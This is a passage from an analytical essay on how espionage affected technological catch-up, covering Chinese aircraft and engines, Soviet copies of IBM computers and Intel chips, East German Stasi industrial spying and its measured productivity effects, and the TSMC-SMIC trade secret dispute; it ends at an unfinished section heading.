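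An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. GE controlled what the engineer handed over, so this operation probably gave China little of value. China might have gained more if the company had noticed the trip later. The hackers took data, but the public record doesn't show how much of it described the most difficult parts or whether Chinese engineers could use it.

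If the hacking helped China develop its own airliner engine, the benefit has been slow to appear. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from GE and its French partner. Its planned Chinese engine, the CJ-1000A, was still being tested in mid-2025, ten years after the hacking described in the charges ended. When the United States suspended exports of the Western engine for several weeks that May, the C919 had no replacement.

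### The case that imitation has become harder

In *Why China has not Caught up yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli treat China's trouble with engines as one result of the growing complexity of weapons. A country saves time and money by copying only if it can easily build up absorptive capacity and the know-how behind foreign designs spreads easily. They think both conditions held for industrial countries before the First World War, but that neither holds for advanced weapons today.

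A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. More parts can interfere with each other in more ways, since 1,000 parts form about 500,000 possible pairs and 300,000 parts form 45 billion. Most of these pairs never affect each other, so the count exaggerates the problem, but it shows why the difficulty can grow much faster than the number of parts.

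Small errors also matter more. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its protection against radar. Knowledge of how to avoid such errors is spread across large organizations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one defector could bring only a small part of it.

Civilian factories help less than they once did, because few commercial products need such precision. Americans spying for the Soviet Union revealed how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools weren't accurate enough to make them. Even the original maker can lose its skills. The United States spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had few records of the process and most of the experts had left.

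The Gillis test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany had little experience with large warships, and its admirals had ignored early intelligence about the design, but it was building ships of the same kind within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

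China had more help. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, hired Western engineers and spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 stealth fighter still took about 20 years to develop, as long as the F-22 had. The Gillis judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and electronics when it entered service in 2017.

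They also say that copying saved China only 14 to 20 percent of the cost of each aircraft. The prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. Lower Chinese wages could explain some of the saving, so the figure is weak evidence of how much copying saved.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that Germany and China started from very different positions. The German steelmaker Krupp already made armor as good as any in the world, and German chemists made excellent propellants. When China began work on the J-20 in the late 1990s, the only combat aircraft it could build by itself were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Germany may have caught up faster both because battleships were simpler and because its industry was closer to the leader's. The Tu-4 gives the Gillis' argument some support, since the Soviet Union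 had a weaker industry than America's but still copied one of the most complex aircraft of its day in two years.

Cheung and colleagues report that in 1985 the CIA judged that stolen Western technology had shortened Soviet weapons research by up to two years for advanced projects and up to five for those at an early stage. Lewis thinks that China would have needed years longer to build a stealth fighter without espionage. The Gillis compare the J-20 with the F-22, not with the aircraft that China would have built without stolen data, so their evidence doesn't contradict either judgment. Lewis also suggests that espionage may have held back China's own capabilities to some degree by discouraging Chinese companies from inventing things.

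### The replies

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as weapons came to share more technology with civilian products. The Gillis quoted him as an example of the view they were attacking. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *Correspondence* (2019), which also includes the Gillis' answer. A central disagreement between Horowitz and the Gillis is whether a strong civilian industry helps a country copy weapons. The Gillis think it helps little, because a stealth fighter needs skills, materials and test facilities that no commercial company has.

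Robert Farley, another political scientist, objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place might be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because a small defect can reveal an aircraft to the enemy. They also pointed out that stealth had spread slowly even though its principles were public. In 1962, a Soviet physicist had published the theory of how objects reflect radar waves. American engineers later used his work to design the first stealth fighter, so the United States gained the most from its publication.

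### Chinese aircraft since 2019

The Gillis have mostly been right about engines. They wrote in 2019 that nobody knew when the J-20's intended engine would be ready, and nearly eight years later new J-20s are still flying without it. But they took the air force's return to Russian engines at a 2018 air show as a sign that the WS-10 was unreliable. China has since put that engine into hundreds of fighters, so it can't be as unreliable as it was then.

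Their judgment of Chinese electronics looks much weaker. They had little direct evidence and reasoned that a country struggling with engines and flight software was unlikely to have mastered radar and the combination of sensor data. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst, reports in RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* that every fighter China now produces has a modern electronically steered radar. Two Chinese air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17, have a longer range than their American and European equivalents. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying Chinese J-10CE fighters used the export version of the PL-15 to shoot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales. Pakistan put the distance at 200 kilometers.

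A missile that outranges the American one can't simply be a copy of it. China may have combined stolen knowledge with its own research, as in the leapfrogging case, though the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Bronk writes that China's air defense missiles have better sensors and guidance than Russia's, and credits China's electronics and software industries. This supports Horowitz's view for radars and missiles, which use many of the same skills as civilian electronics. Fighter engines fit the Gillis' view better, because China's civilian industry had no successful large jet engine to learn from.

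Production has grown even faster than quality. Bronk estimates from public sources that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and was building 20 a year, and that by late 2025 it had about 300 and was building 120 a year. The United States bought fewer than 200 F-22s and ended production in 2011, so China overtook a fleet that had stopped growing. American factories have instead built more than 1,000 F-35s, many for allies. Bronk concludes that Western air superiority over the western Pacific is "no longer guaranteed".

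China is also testing new designs that don't copy any American aircraft in service. The largest, which Western analysts call the J-36, has no tail and three engines. The third engine may make up for the limited power of Chinese engines, though an aircraft this large might need it anyway. *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that test flights and design changes were continuing in September 2026.

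Stolen designs don't show a rival how to use an aircraft. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis which found that China attributes American success with stealth to advanced technology. According to the analysis, that success came mainly from using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. But China can also learn how to use aircraft from foreign instructors. Bronk reports that significant numbers of former Western aircrew have trained Chinese pilots, whose exercises have become much more realistic since 2020.

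## Soviet copying of Western computers and chips

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to build their general-purpose computers to the design of IBM's System/360. They called the new machines Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". Tupolev's engineers had only had to match one finished bomber, whereas IBM's computers kept improving. Soviet factories later copied American microprocessors too, usually producing a counterpart within ten years of the original, but they never caught up.

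### Why the planners chose IBM

Soviet designers could build an excellent computer. The BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow completed in the late 1960s, was a little under half as fast as the best American machines, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*. But factories built only about 350 of them in 20 years. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Programs written for one Soviet model often wouldn't run on another.

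IBM had dealt with that problem in 1964 by announcing the System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same software. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences revealed plans for a similar family at about that time. If Soviet machines used IBM's instructions, they could in principle run programs that IBM and its customers had already written. The design had also succeeded commercially, so the planners wouldn't be relying on an untried one.

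Ready-made software was a strong reason to copy IBM's computers. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who headed the government's commission on computing, judged in 1969 that Soviet software was at roughly the American level of 1960, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. IBM's manuals were also easy to get. V. K. Levin, Ryad's deputy chief designer, recalls in the museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them.

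Dorodnitsyn's commission chose the IBM design in January 1967. According to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), the only opponent was the Ukrainian computer scientist Viktor Glushkov. That October, Glushkov and Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural family of computers, warned the responsible ministry that it would be building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s. They wanted a Soviet family that drew on foreign ideas without copying them. Rameev's Urals came closest to this, but they were only partly compatible with each other, and the fastest performed just 100,000 operations a second.

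A second dispute, in 1969, was about which foreign design to follow. Rameev and a deputy minister, Mikhail Sulim, now wanted to work with the British company ICL. ICL's System 4 closely resembled IBM's machines, and the company offered full documentation and training, which an American embargo prevented IBM from providing.

Rameev took notes at the meeting that settled the matter in December. Sulim estimated that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years. Lebedev said that IBM's design didn't suit very large machines, and he thought Soviet programmers would learn more from the British. V. V. Przhiyalkovsky, later Ryad's chief designer, answered that switching would waste finished design work and delay the project by up to a year and a half. East Germany was also far along with its own IBM-style machine. The minister chose IBM, and Rameev and Sulim left their posts.

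The Soviets chose to copy American computers rather than work with the British company ICL. Malinovsky, who worked at Glushkov's institute, presents this decision as a disaster. Levin says it mattered little because the British and American designs were so alike. He is right about the designs, but ICL was also offering to teach, and its engineers could have passed on knowledge that wasn't in any manual.

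### What the CIA found in 1980

CIA analysts later compared the Ryads in detail with the American computers they were based on. Their secret study, *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), shows that the designers had copied IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions that programs can use and the format of their data, but that no Ryad exactly matched an IBM model in its underlying design.

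One reason was microcode, the lowest layer of software, which turns each instruction into steps for the circuits. IBM had written its microcode for its own components, so it was practically useless on Soviet ones. The Soviets seem to have tried it anyway in their first small model, the ES-1020, which may be why the early machines failed. They then had to write their own microcode. Hungarian engineers tried to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 but could not.

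Soviet engineers tried to reproduce a standard series of Texas Instruments chips. American manufacturers made such circuits switch faster by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip. Soviet factories probably couldn't do this, so the designers added an extra transistor to each circuit. The analysts inferred that Soviet production methods were five to seven years behind American ones.

East German engineers did better with the same IBM design. Their ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system and was somewhat faster than the comparable IBM machine. Its circuit boards were an original design and nearly as good as Western ones.

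The ES-1050, the largest of the first Ryads, had problems where its Soviet designers departed from proven practice. They chose a fast type of circuit that ran extremely hot and mounted it on boards with 12 layers of wiring. Western journals had praised multilayer boards, but American engineers had lost enthusiasm for them because so many were defective, and they typically used no more than four layers. The Soviet designers may not have noticed this change. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or didn't work at all, for long periods after installation.

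Copying software saved less time than the planners had hoped. Western experts judged that the Soviets and their allies took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences between the machines caused many faults, and young programmers disliked the tedious work. Few people had experience integrating and testing large programs, a skill the analysts thought was hard to learn from documents. The commands were still in English, so some operators needed a dictionary. An earlier CIA paper, *Soviet Ryad Computer Program*, put the whole project at least three years behind schedule.

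The analysts concluded that public manuals and confidential IBM papers had helped the Ryad designers more than actual IBM computers had. Tupolev's engineers, by contrast, had copied the Tu-4 from actual B-29s. Documents were probably more useful for the Ryad because compatibility depends on what a computer does with each instruction, which IBM had written down. From the hardware, the Soviets mostly learned about circuits that their factories couldn't make.

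Customers also got much less help than IBM's did, with poor maintenance and instructions. Some ES-1020 installations had fires, perhaps partly because of the circuit board material.

### Checking the CIA's forecast

The analysts estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. They expected the lag to grow, and thought that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the seven-year figure describes new products and the 15-year figure includes all the old machines still in use.

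Rameev later collected figures that make it possible to check the forecast. Malinovsky reprints his count of the 13,613 general-purpose computers in the Soviet Union on January 1, 1989, with the IBM model that came closest to each main type in speed. Grouped by date, they look like this:

| Date of the equivalent IBM model | Share of Soviet computers |
|---|---|
| 1965, plus various machines dating from 1965 to 1970 | 37% |
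| 1971 to 1973 | 18% |
| 1976 to 1978 | 31% |
| 1980 | 0.3% |
| Other models, many of them imports from the 1970s | 13% |

The middle machine in this ranking matched an IBM model of 1971, so the CIA was almost exactly right about the computers in use.

Its prediction that new models would fall further behind is harder to confirm. In Rameev's table, the six types that entered production between 1974 and 1979 came an average of 4.3 years after their IBM equivalents, and the four from the 1980s came 5.8 years after. This increase is small and based on only ten types. Rameev also matched the machines by speed alone. IBM was still releasing slow, cheap models, so a Soviet computer could match a recent IBM model and still be far slower than IBM's fastest.

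CIA analysts estimated the American lead again in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), by comparing the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. They put the lead at between three years, for internal memory, and more than ten, for fast magnetic disks, and expected it to grow slightly. They thought it would be several years longer if they could count quality and the number of machines. In the five years after the first Ryads appeared, the bloc built about 5,000 of them, while IBM sold about 35,000 System/360 machines.

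### The Soviet 8080

A microprocessor puts a computer's central processor on a single chip. Intel introduced one of the most successful, the 8080, in 1974. Soviet planners couldn't tell which Western design would win, so they decided to copy several. According to CPU Shack (2022), the Soviet Union copied Intel's chips, Bulgaria copied Motorola's and East Germany copied Zilog's.

Yakovlev writes in *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor* (2021) that an institute in Kiev began work on the 8080 in August 1976 and completed prototypes in 1977 and 1978. The CIA dates the Soviet version, the K580, to 1978, four years after the original, and about half of that time had passed before the institute started work. The K580 ran the same programs as the 8080, but photographs of the bare chip in Zeptobars' *KR580IK80A* (2012) show that the engineers laid out the circuit differently. For six other American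 microprocessors, the CIA found lags of four to seven years. The Soviets never matched Intel's next major designs, the 80286 and 80386.

A country that copies computers or chips can't start until the leader's product exists. It then has to obtain the product or its documents, adapt the design to its own factories and begin production. Working faster shortens this lag but can't remove it, so if the leader keeps improving, each copy is out of date when it comes out. The Soviet bomb program didn't have this problem, because a copy of the 1945 bomb was still a usable weapon in 1949.

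Compatibility also made it harder to stop copying, because each new program and each trained operator made the Soviets more dependent on IBM's design. IBM's engineers therefore largely decided what Ryad's designers would have to build next. The CIA analysts noticed that IBM was moving parts of its operating system into confidential microcode, and they expected the Soviets to respond by spying on IBM itself.

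Drawings became less useful as chips got smaller, because Soviet factories lacked the equipment to make the smaller chips. The factories also had less practice making chips. Non-communist companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower. American manufacturers said that by producing in large volumes, they had quickly learned which steps spoiled the most chips.

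Even buying a whole factory didn't solve these problems. A Japanese company built the Soviets a plant in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires with a thin magnetic coating. The company handed the plant over in December 1976, the year it stopped making such memory itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5 percent of capacity. The equipment worked, but the quality of the Soviet metals was too poor.

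### Planted designs and the Farewell affair

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, exposed Directorate T in 1981. His papers damaged Soviet collection because Western governments learned from them what the KGB wanted and who was collecting it. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov for treason.

The evidence that the CIA planted doctored designs is much thinner and comes mainly from Weiss's account. Besides the altered chips and factory plans, he mentions flawed turbines on a Soviet gas pipeline and says that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. He gives few verifiable details. The shuttle claim is hard to believe, because the Soviet shuttle looked very much like the one NASA flew and completed its only flight successfully in 1988.

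The best-known story comes from Thomas Reed, a former member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff. He wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had let the Soviets steal pipeline-control software with a hidden fault. In the summer of 1982, he said, the software raised the pressure in a Siberian pipeline until it exploded with the force of about three kilotons of TNT.

Weiss doesn't mention an explosion, though he would have had good reason to boast of one. He made his proposal only in January 1982, which would have left about six months to alter the software, get it into Soviet hands and have it running. A former KGB chief in the region, who had his own reasons to deny a CIA success, said that a pipeline there had exploded that April because of bad construction work and that crews had repaired it quickly. No released document is known to confirm Reed's story, and it probably didn't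 happen as he told it.

Planted designs can't explain the Soviet lag in computers, which was already about seven years in the mid-1970s, well before Weiss made his proposal. Genuine information could also mislead the Soviets, as it did when the designers of the ES-1050 followed the Western enthusiasm for multilayer boards.

### Whether copying caused the lag

Cappiello argues in *Minding the Gap* (2010) that the Soviet Union made itself dependent on the West when it gave up much of its original computer research for reverse engineering. She quotes Sulim's later verdict that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." But Sulim had wanted to work from ICL's design, which was also foreign, so his regret doesn't show that the Soviets should have relied on their own designs.

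The slowness of the early Ryads is better evidence that copying displaced Soviet research. Kuzminskiy (2023) points out that they were slower than the BESM-6, which was already in use. Even a top 1978 model ran at only 700,000 operations a second. However, Ryad's designers weren't aiming mainly at scientific calculation, the BESM-6's specialty.

The lag was also growing before the copying began. In 1967 the Soviet leadership admitted that its earlier efforts had failed and that advanced countries were still pulling ahead, according to declassified papers cited in *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025). *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, 2026) attributes the later delays to sharp funding cuts, planning errors, a shortage of specialists and poor coordination with Soviet allies.

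In 1985, CIA analysts blamed similar weaknesses. The planning system couldn't react quickly when a design changed, and factories met their quotas at the expense of quality. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, so they often repeated it. These weaknesses would have hurt original Soviet designs as much as copies. Lebedev's institute went on designing its own large computers, yet the CIA didn't expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American one. Ryad may have drawn money and people away from that work, but the institute wasn't held back by having to follow IBM.

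Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, defends Ryad as the adoption of an international standard that gave Soviet users much better software than they had before. He admits that the machines were unreliable and that the most powerful ones came late. His defense is fair for ordinary users, because a purely Soviet family of computers would have needed an entire software library of its own, and the country had too few programmers to write one.

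Poor industry and planning therefore probably account for most of the lag, although copying may have made it harder to close later. The CIA's estimate of the lag in the mid-1970s was lower than Weiss's for 1970 and Sagdeev's for the 1980s, but the three sources measured different things. If their figures were comparable, they would fit a program that gained from copying at first and then fell back, but American progress in microelectronics could have produced much the same pattern even if the Soviets had never copied IBM.

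## East Germany's industrial espionage in the West

East Germany offers a better test of espionage's effects than the Soviet Union, whose record can't show how its computers would have developed without copying. The East German secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of what its spies brought home, and economists have used it to compare industries that received many stolen papers with industries that received few.

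The SIRA database survived the fall of the East German state largely by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson explain in their 2017 working paper that Stasi evaluators recorded each item's date, source and keywords, then passed the item to factories and laboratories that might want it.

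The median informant, out of 2,968, sent four items. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344. Many others were mid-ranking engineers at Western companies such as Texas Instruments. East German companies could place orders with the Stasi, which had an office inside Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics firm, and supplied it with material worth more than 8 million West German marks between 1977 and 1989. Scholars who had praised the company as unusually inventive for a socialist one did not know how much it owed to spies.

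### Measuring what the stolen papers did

East German output of microcomputers rose along with the number of Stasi reports mentioning the chipmakers Intel and Zilog, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). That doesn't prove the reports helped, because a growing industry would also have asked for more of them. Glitz and Meyersson therefore compared 16 industries in both Germanys over two decades.

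For each industry, they calculated the growth of total factor productivity:

productivity growth = growth in output per worker − α × growth in capital per worker

where α is capital's share of output, which the working paper set at about a third. In the average East German industry, output per worker grew about 9 percent every three years. Additional capital accounts for roughly half of this, and the other 4.6 percent counts as productivity growth. That remainder includes better technology, but also better management and any errors in the data. Published East German statistics were often propaganda, so the two economists used figures that Gerhard Heske had reconstructed from confidential internal records.

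The researchers matched the stolen items to industries by assigning as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could. An item about electrochemistry and optoelectronics, for example, counted once for chemicals and once for electronics. They matched 151,627 items this way, about two-thirds of them related to computers and electronics. Weapons and aerospace were not among the 16 industries, although "military technology" was the second most common keyword. The results therefore don't show how much the spying helped the armed forces of East Germany or its allies.

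The main equation is, in simplified form,

change in the gap = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + η × patent gap − θ × starting gap + industry and period effects + error

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, so it measures a difference in performance rather than a time lag. The equation relates the change in the gap over three years to the items that arrived in the previous three years. If ρ is negative, the gap narrowed more, or widened less, in industries that had received more stolen information.

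The other terms control for other explanations. Patent applications are a proxy for research spending because no consistent spending figures exist. The starting gap is included because industries that are far behind often catch up even without espionage. The industry effects remove constant differences between industries, and the period effects remove anything that affected all industries at once.

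In the working paper, ρ was −0.049. The average industry received about 1.5 items per million euros of output every three years. An industry that received 1.4 more than average, a typical variation, narrowed its gap by about 7 percent.

A comparison between industries can't detect harm that affected all of them equally. East Germany spent billions on microelectronics, and some of that money presumably came from other industries. If those industries fell behind as a result, the damage could even appear in the equation as a benefit of spying elsewhere.

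### Whether spying caused the gains

The Stasi had more to steal in industries where West Germany was inventing quickly, which would make espionage look less useful than it was. The Stasi may also have concentrated on industries that the East German government already expected to do well, which would make espionage look more useful than it was.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this partly by looking at informants who suddenly stopped reporting. Suppose an engineer who has been sending 30 papers a year about plastics retires. The plastics industry then receives less information, for a reason that has nothing to do with its prospects. If it then does worse than other industries, the papers were probably helping. The economists counted only informants who had sent more than 20 items a year. They don't know why each one stopped. The method would exaggerate the benefit if West German police had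 caught more spies in fast-moving industries, but the economists found no sign of this.

Glitz and Meyersson's second method used only the informants who were already active in 1970, since the Stasi couldn't have placed them in response to later needs. The table gives results from their 2020 appendix. The last column comes from a test designed for small numbers of industries, and researchers usually want a figure of 5 percent or less.

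| Method | Effect of one more item per million euros of output on the West-to-East productivity ratio | Probability of so large an effect if spying did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, three-year periods | −5% | 1% |
| Same, without overlapping periods | −5% | 5% |
| Informants already active in 1970 | −7% | 15% |
| Informants who stopped | −11% | 15% |
| One-year periods | −3% | 11% |
| Five-year periods | −3% | 30% |

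All six estimates are in the same direction, but only the first two are reasonably secure. The methods meant to rule out other explanations gave larger but much less certain estimates. The result also depends on measuring stolen items relative to an industry's output. When the economists used items per worker or the number of items, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The placebo tests are more reassuring. If the equation were only picking up something peculiar to West German industry, the stolen papers would also appear to narrow West Germany's lead over countries that never received them. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson tested this with 18 other countries, including France, Japan and the United States. Only Luxembourg showed an effect that was statistically significant even by a lenient standard, and it was in the opposite direction. With 18 countries, chance alone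 would produce one or two such results.

They also found that the gap narrowed because East German productivity rose. West German productivity growth didn't measurably fall, probably because companies in the two countries seldom competed for the same customers.

Where the two sides compete, theft can hurt the leader directly. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examined 164 publicly known incidents, most of which benefited China. Within five years, revenue and research spending at the American companies that lost secrets fell by roughly 40 percent. Companies that spies targeted without success showed no such decline. Exports from the affected American industries also fell, but Chinese exporters did not visibly gain market share. A gap can therefore narrow because the leader loses ground, even if the thief gains little. Known cases may be more damaging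 than typical ones, so the average loss from espionage is probably smaller.

### How much East Germany gained

In their final article, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower without espionage, which means spying raised it by about 15 percent. If West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's, East Germany was at about 28 percent of the West German level and would have been at 24 percent without its spies. The American Economic Association puts the value of the espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

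The size of the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. The 2017 working paper implied a loss of only about 6 percent without espionage, after allowing for the extra research East Germany would have done instead. The paper valued even this smaller benefit at 4.6 billion euros a year, far more than the foreign intelligence service's operating budget of some tens of millions of marks. That budget excludes what factories spent on using the material.

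The appendix figures imply that productivity in the average East German industry grew by about 1.3 percent a year. A 15 percent gain therefore equals about 11 years of growth, but it built up over nearly two decades, so it wasn't a discontinuity. Some factories may still have made sudden jumps, which three-year averages for whole industries would hide.

Spying can help a country even while the gap widens, as happened in electronics. According to the working paper, West German productivity in computers and electronics rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The economists calculated that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage.

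### Where the papers helped most

That calculation probably overstates how much espionage helped the electronics program, because it assumes that a stolen item helped every industry equally. Elsewhere in the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson divided the industries into quarters by how far they were behind West Germany. An additional item per million euros of output reduced the logarithm of the productivity ratio by 0.388 in the closest quarter, 0.128 in the next and 0.065 in the third. In the quarter furthest behind, the effect was 0.032 and could have been due to chance.

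Differences in absorptive capacity would produce this pattern. Electronics had the fourth-largest average gap of the 16 industries in the final article's appendix, so the Stasi collected most heavily for an industry where each paper probably helped least.

A small share of the intelligence the Stasi gathered produced most of the benefit. In 1980 the Stasi began to grade items from one to five, and its evaluators called only 2.8 percent of those graded "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect, while the two-thirds graded average had no detectable effect. The grades were an imperfect guide, since items in the second-best category also showed no clear benefit and some that the evaluators had considered poor apparently helped.

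If most of the benefit came from a few papers, the number of items a spy service collects is a poor measure of how much it narrows a gap. In that case, the gains could also have reached individual factories in uneven steps, even though the Stasi received thousands of items every year.

### Fewer East German inventions

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper, an increase of 1.4 items per million euros of output was associated with about 0.16 fewer East German patent applications per million euros, a drop equal to roughly half the average. West German patenting did not change.

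This is the most direct measurement of displacement in any of the historical cases, but patent counts may overstate the displacement. A factory that has copied a Western design has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers worked hard to make the copy. The result also fell just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

Spying displaced some of East Germany's own research, but this offset only part of the benefit. The economists calculated that without spies, East Germany would have done enough extra research to make up about a quarter of the lost productivity. Meyersson told *Science*, in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up." He did not think it could make a country a world leader.

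The harm could have grown later, as in the worked example of a follower whose own research slows after a theft, but the data end in 1989, too early to show this. Unification then ended the spying but also exposed East German companies to Western competition almost overnight, so we can't tell from their collapse what losing the spies alone would have done. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether dependence on stolen technology made the collapse worse.

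### Macrakis and the one-megabit chip

Kristie Macrakis, a historian who spent more than a decade studying the Stasi's databases, judged that the agency's industrial espionage ultimately failed. According to the publisher's description of her 2008 book, *Seduced by Secrets*, the Stasi "overestimated the power of secrets to solve problems". She argued that spies need secrecy while scientists need openness, and that East German research suffered as the state put more of its resources into theft.

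She accepted that East Germany had early successes, such as copying IBM's System/360, which the Soviet Union was also copying. It ran into trouble when it tried to catch up in advanced microelectronics. According to Marotz's *On the way to world class* (2021), a 1977 report to the ruling party's Central Committee put the country up to nine years behind the leaders. The government responded with billions for research and more spying.

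The main goal became a memory chip that could hold one megabit, or about 35 typewritten pages. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for samples of such a chip and documents about it. In May and June 1988 a source with the code name Zelter delivered a sample and papers on manufacturing. On September 3 of that year another source, Joker, obtained what the files describe as the technology for the chip.

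Nine days later, officials presented East Germany's one-megabit chip, the U61000, to the party leadership, according to the German newspaper Jungle World. If the date in the files is right, Joker's material came too late to help with the prototype, though it could still have been useful for production. The U61000 was the first chip of its kind in the Eastern Bloc, so East Germany may have pulled ahead of its allies. But Western companies were already developing chips that held four times as much data.

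Zatlin's *Out of Sight* (2008), a study of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the Stasi's most capable technology smugglers, similarly concludes that smuggled samples of Toshiba and Intel chips did not narrow the technology gap. As with turbine blades, the samples revealed little about how to manufacture the chips.

Macrakis and the two economists applied different standards. Macrakis asked whether East Germany had become a leader in the technologies it cared about most, and it had not. The economists compared its industries' productivity with what it would have been without spies, and found that espionage had probably raised it on balance. Their own figures for electronics support her conclusion, since the gap grew there even though the industry received most of the stolen material.

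Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017) quotes her as saying that the 2017 study had "basically quantified" her own findings, and she didn't regard it as a refutation. She wanted researchers to look next at how individual companies had used the information they ordered, which industry averages can't show.

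## Chip-making secrets since 2000

Smuggled chips had taught East Germany little about manufacturing. Since 2000, companies trying to catch up have sought the manufacturing process itself, by copying documents and hiring the engineers who developed it. In most known cases, a Chinese company was pursuing technology from one in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or the Netherlands. By 2026 the best Chinese factories were roughly five or six years behind in both memory chips and the logic chips that carry out calculations.

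### Why a recipe isn't enough

A chip factory builds chips in layers on a thin silicon disk called a wafer. For each layer, machines add a film of material, print a pattern on it with light and etch part of it away. The recipe for one Samsung memory chip has about 615 steps and specifies the machine, order and conditions for each. The steps affect one another, so engineers must tune them together over many trial runs.

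A factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, is the best test of how well it has mastered a process. If each of 615 steps went right 99 percent of the time and the errors were independent, about one chip in 500 would work. At 99.9 percent per step the yield would be 54 percent, and at 99.99 percent it would be 94 percent. Real errors aren't independent, and manufacturers can repair some memory chips with spare cells, but a factory with a nearly correct recipe can still lose money on every wafer.

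Yield also depends on the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a fault. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−faults per square centimeter × chip area in square centimeters)

For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a cheap phone chip of about 29 square millimeters and a Huawei flagship chip of about 140. At one fault per two square centimeters, 87 percent of the small chips would work but only 50 percent of the large ones. A follower can therefore start selling small chips long before it can make large ones cheaply.

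### TSMC against SMIC

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the largest manufacturer of chips that other companies design. SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, is its main rival in mainland China. In 2005 SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million to settle a lawsuit, according to Taiwan Today (2009). TSMC soon sued again, saying SMIC was still using its secrets.

TSMC accused SMIC of copying TSMC documents word for word, including the typing errors, and using them in SMIC's 0.13-micron and more advanced processes. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* reports that a California jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade secret claims. SMIC settled days later, in November 2009, for $200 million in cash plus shares and warrants. CNIPA's *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement* puts the settlement's total value at $290.2 million. TSMC (2009) said the settlement fully protected the secrets SMIC still held.

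The documents stolen from TSMC may have helped SMIC get started, but they didn't keep it close to TSMC. SMIC began making 90-nanometer chips in about 2006, two years after TSMC, and 28-nanometer chips in about 2015, four years after. The documents described processes that TSMC was already replacing, and SMIC had to develop the later ones with less money and experience.

### Liang Mong-song

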